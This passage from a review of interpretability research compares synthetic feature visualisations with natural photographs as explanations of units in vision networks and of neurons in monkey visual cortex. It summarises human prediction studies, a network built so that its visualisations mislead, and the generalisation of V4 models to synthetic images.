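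In 2026, Wang and Ponce also ran their two generators on artificial units. The texture generator's images produced higher activations than the object generator's in every layer they tested, even the last one, whose units represent object categories. They did not compare these images with photographs, but the result shows that a search restricted to realistic objects can miss stronger triggers for artificial units too. In the monkeys' posterior inferotemporal cortex, by contrast, the two generators' final images were about equally effective.

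### What would settle the question for one unit

Most of these experiments measure which images excite a unit more. To show that photographs missed a trigger, a researcher would have to do more:

1. Choose a large photograph collection, write down what excites the unit in it, and set the threshold $\theta$ for a strong response before starting any search.
2. Search with at least two generators, from many starting points, and keep every image that exceeds $\theta$ as well as the strongest.
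3. Ask people who do not know the activations to pick out the images that lack the feature in the written description.
4. Test those images again, mixed with the best photographs, and repeat each one many times if the unit is a living neuron.
5. Identify what might be exciting the unit in them, and make new pairs of images with and without it.
6. Look for the same feature in the photographs.

If the images still exceed $\theta$ in the new test, the written description is incomplete. If adding the suspected feature raises the response and removing it lowers the response, the researcher knows what the description left out. The last step shows whether the collection lacked this feature or someone overlooked it. If photographs with the feature also excite the unit strongly, looking at them more carefully would have been enough to find it.

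Bardon and colleagues came close to this with the face neurons. They started from an established label, found images that excited the neurons as much as faces did, and asked people whether those images showed faces. They did not isolate the features responsible or search a large photograph collection for them. Ding and colleagues built new images from their description and searched millions of natural ones. But they looked for variations on a neuron's best image, so their method could have missed an unrelated trigger.

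A search that finds no new trigger doesn't prove that natural images missed none. The generator may be unable to produce the missing trigger, as the object generator apparently was in V1, or every search may have ended at a local maximum other than the missing trigger. For a small artificial network, a verifier could in principle rule out a missing trigger. For a living neuron, researchers can show that the photographs missed a trigger but can't rule out that they did.

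## Do synthetic images predict the response to natural ones?

A synthetic image can excite a unit more than any photograph and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. Suppose the image synthesized to excite the clock unit most shows concentric rings. Someone who has seen only the rings might expect the unit to respond to an archery target but not to a square clock, and could be wrong about both. Supporters of synthesis expect synthetic images to help with such predictions, while supporters of natural images think photographs help more. Several experiments have tested this by asking people to make the predictions.

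### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test of units inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it least. The images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the wave-based method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that excites the channel more.

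In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the chance rate of 50% with no references. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, a success rate of $c$ means that they knew it in a fraction $2c - 1$ of trials, which is 84% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. Correct answers also came 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs.

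A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One that strongly excites the unit | 73% | about 65% |
| Nine that strongly excite it and nine that excite it least | 91% | 72% |

People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. Photographs also remained more helpful than synthetic images for units that the inventors of the synthesis method had picked out as easy to interpret.

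The test favours photographs, however. The right answer was always one of the photographs that excite the unit most, and such photographs tend to share a subject, as the top sentences did for units in BERT. If all nine reference photographs show clocks on church towers, a participant will correctly choose a tenth church tower without knowing whether the unit responds to clocks, towers or sky. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, and that supporters of synthesis claim it shows this more precisely. That reply is fair for photographs, but participants never had to predict the response to an unnatural image, so the experiment does not test whether units have triggers that photographs lack.

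### Covering part of a photograph

People cannot use the subject of two images to choose between them if both show the same scene. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy excites the unit more. If a synthetic image shows that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face, people who have seen it should know that covering the eye lowers the activation more than covering another part of the face.

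Fifty people recruited online took the test with each type of reference:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred outside the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People did better than chance without references because some squares obviously hide more than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see would have scored 63%. The references therefore added little, whatever their type. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

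Synthetic images did not show causes better than photographs did, although this is supposed to be their strength. Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier experiment, which suggests that part of that lead came from matching subjects. However, the test could have missed a modest advantage for either type of reference. The square covers 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel picture, so it can hide an eye, an ear and some of the background together. For some photographs, the two copies also differed little in activation, and people tended to do worse on those.

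### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

All of these results come from InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. They again had people choose between two photographs, this time for 767 units in nine networks, from InceptionV1 (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt (89 million). More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

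With photographs as references, people were correct about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. Synthetic images helped more for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

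The researchers then made the choice harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs to be judged from less extreme points in the unit's range. The strong photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about one photograph in a hundred excites the unit more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references. It also fell sharply with photographs as references, and fell further when the photographs to be judged came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

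Results for photographs that activate a unit moderately matter more for understanding its ordinary behaviour than results at the extremes, because the top photographs account for very little of a unit's total effect on the network, as Oikarinen and Weng found. Synthetic images help people recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, but apparently don't help them much in predicting its response to photographs that activate it moderately. Top-ranked photographs have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Some units may also respond to different things at different levels of activation, as the snow unit did with dogs. For those units, an image of what produces the strongest response would not show what produces weaker ones.

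### Confidence and elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They repeated it for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out whichever photograph resembled the weakly exciting references. This also affects the comparison between networks, because ResNet-50 had scored higher on the original test (83% against 80%) but the transformer was further above its own baseline.

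Elimination could have helped people more when the references were photographs, because a weakly exciting photograph is easier to match with another photograph than with a synthetic image. But elimination can't explain the whole difference. In the experiment with 23 people, participants did better with photographs even when they saw only one strongly exciting image and so couldn't use elimination.

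Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants studied a unit's synthetic image, made with MACO, along with nine photographs that excite the unit and maps of where in each photograph it responds. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to respond, or described in words what it responds to. The units were directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from six vision transformers. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. The analysis covered 377 people.

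| Network | Location score (chance is 50) | Similarity between different people's descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. A network's performance on other visual tasks did not predict how well people understood its units.

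Because everyone saw synthetic images and photographs together, these scores don't show how much either contributed. People were most confident about the units of DINOv2, even though they were worst at finding the location for these units and agreed least in their descriptions. A picture that people find clear may therefore still mislead them, which weakens the evidence from studies in which people rate pictures without making predictions. In one part of the 58-person user study for *VITAL*, participants judged how well a synthetic image reflected the photographs that most excite a unit. The method builds its images to share the statistics of such photographs, so a high rating shows that it succeeded in this but doesn't show that anyone could predict the unit's response to a new image.

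### Whether a network processes both kinds of image alike

Researchers can also test this without human participants by comparing how the network processes natural and synthetic images. A photograph of a cat and a synthetic "cat" might activate the same unit through quite different paths in the network, in which case the synthetic image would not explain the unit's response to the photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues first built a network in which this happens by design. They added a unit $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during synthesis. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ that of a unit that responds to doughnuts, and $k$ a very large number. Their new unit then computes

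$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max\big(0,\ F - k(1-E)\big)$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, where $E = 1$, so the unit responds to feathers. During synthesis, $E = 0$ removes the second term, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Making this change to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Ordinary networks contain no such switch, but they may still process the two kinds of image differently. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues examined the output units of an unaltered InceptionV1, because everyone knows which class each of those is for. In every layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations that two images produce, using the rank order of the activations. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between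 photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{syn}}$ the average between a class's synthetic images and its photographs. The score for a layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if cat photographs correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.2 with photographs of aeroplanes, a synthetic cat that correlates at 0.23 with the cat photographs scores 0.1. A score of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

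The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because exciting a unit in the last layer, as the search does, requires suitable activations in the layers just before it. The researchers add that similar activations in late layers do not prove that the network processed the two kinds of image in the same way to reach them.

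Synthetic images might score lower because they are meant to differ from photographs. If cats often sit on sofas, two photographs of cats will both excite units for cushions, while a synthetic cat without a sofa will score lower for leaving out something irrelevant. A score near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because some of those layers respond to parts of objects, and a synthetic cat should share at least its ears and fur with real ones. Differences in the earliest layers matter less, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful synthetic image may have different edges and colours from a photograph.

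They recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it. They also advise anyone who proposes a new method to run this check, but warn that passing it is necessary, not sufficient. Their theorems support this caution by showing that a unit's extremes alone don't determine its other responses. Still, the people who scored 82% with synthetic references had learned something about how units respond to photographs. Synthetic images can therefore be useful, at least for telling the extremes apart, even when the network processes them very differently from photographs.

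### Methods designed to stay close to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* tested its method of altering photographs with a version of the check. The method's search includes a penalty that keeps the activations in a chosen layer close to those the original photograph produces. Images from conventional synthesis again did badly, but images made by the new method correlated with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs did with each other. A moderate penalty worked best. Without a penalty, the results were more like conventional synthetic images, while a very strong one left the photograph almost unaltered and lowered the score in later layers.

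An image can score higher than real photographs by exaggerating what they have in common. Suppose each cat photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern that all cats share and an equally strong, unrelated pattern peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5. If the method doubles the shared pattern in one of them, its correlation with the others rises to $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.63. The altered image is more typical of cats than a real photograph is, which may be useful, but it doesn't show more accurately what the unit responds to.

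Images that begin as photographs can also mislead. The output unit for school buses was among those that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most. When the researchers altered the photograph to excite that unit, the picture changed a great deal, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. To prevent such mistakes, the paper recommends showing changes only in the regions that already contributed to the response.

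It also reports a small test in which participants saw a photograph that excites a unit strongly but in an unusual way, then chose which of two similar photographs also excites it. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing the unit's top photographs, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper describes the advantage of accentuation as statistically significant, but the standard errors are about 5 points each, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance. The low scores for both methods suggest that unusual responses are hard to predict from any picture.

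*VITAL* searches for images whose activations resemble those of real photographs. In the layer before the output of ResNet-50, its images of five dog breeds landed among the photographs of the right breed, while images from the wave-based method gathered at one point far from any photograph. Similar activations are expected from a method with this objective, so they are only weak evidence of a good explanation. Comparing activations can expose a synthetic image that the network processes differently from photographs, but it can't show whether the image adds to what we can learn from the photographs themselves. A method that simply returned a photograph of the right class would do as well in this comparison as any other photograph.

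### From natural images to synthetic ones

Researchers have also tested the opposite prediction, from natural images to synthetic ones, on living neurons. If natural images determined a neuron's response rule, a model that fits the responses to them should also predict the responses to synthetic images. Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested this in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, using recordings from area V4 of three macaques. Each model predicts a neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of an image network. The "naturalistic" images each showed a computer-rendered object at a random position in front of an unrelated photograph. The researchers chose the weights using half of these images, then tested the model on the other half and on abstract patterns that a search had produced.

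With ResNet-50 as the network, the correlations between predicted and actual responses were as follows:

| Correlation | Share of neurons, naturalistic images | Share of neurons, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | None | 40% |

The researchers included only neurons that responded consistently when an image was repeated, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also appeared with other networks among the 38 they studied. Networks that were better at recognising objects in unusual pictures were no better at predicting responses to synthetic images, but networks trained to resist adversarial images often were.

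When the researchers chose the weights using synthetic images instead, the model predicted responses to other synthetic images better but was almost useless for the naturalistic ones. This result comes closest to answering the question directly for living neurons. Knowing how a V4 neuron responds to these synthetic images was not enough to predict, with this kind of model, how it responds to objects in scenes.

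The failures could have two causes. The network's activations may lack something that the neuron responds to, so no choice of weights would work for both kinds of image. Or suitable weights may exist, but one kind of image isn't enough to identify them, as with skis that always appear with snow. Another of the study's results supports the second explanation. For many neurons, models built from different layers of ResNet-50 predicted the responses to naturalistic images about equally well, but those built from later layers were much better on synthetic images. So even in real recordings, without a contrived rule, several rules fitted the natural test set, and distinguishing them required stimuli from outside it.

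Digital twins are models of the same general kind, so a twin that accurately predicts responses to held-back photographs may still mispredict the response to a synthetic image. This is a good reason to also test synthetic images on the animal, as Ding and colleagues did.

### Crossing the two kinds of image

The experiments with people varied the reference images but tested everyone on photographs. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the test images too. One group would study a unit's top photographs, another an equal number of synthetic images, and a third a mixture. A control group would see photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, to measure how well people do by elimination and guesswork. Everyone would then predict the unit's activation for the same new images. Researchers would score the predictions by their correlation with the actual activations,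 because choosing between two extremes is too easy.

The new images should include photographs drawn evenly from the unit's whole range, pairs of photographs that differ in one feature, and synthetic images from a generator not used to make the references. If the group that studied synthetic images did as well as the others on the ordinary photographs, the main objection to synthesis would fail. If it did better only on the pairs, people would have learned from synthetic images what causes a response, but not how the unit behaves across its range. If it succeeded only on the images from the other generator, synthesis would teach people little beyond unnatural triggers. The units should come from hidden layers and include polysemantic ones, because a single picture is most likely to fail for those.

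For living neurons, a model could replace the participants. Researchers would fit one version to responses to photographs, one to responses to synthetic images, and one to responses to a mix of the two, using the same total number of images for each. They would then test all three versions on new photographs, new synthetic images and line drawings. If the version fitted to the mix predicted responses to both kinds well, the earlier failures would have come from test sets that were too narrow. If it still failed, the problem would be the model, and showing the animal more images of either kind would not fix it.
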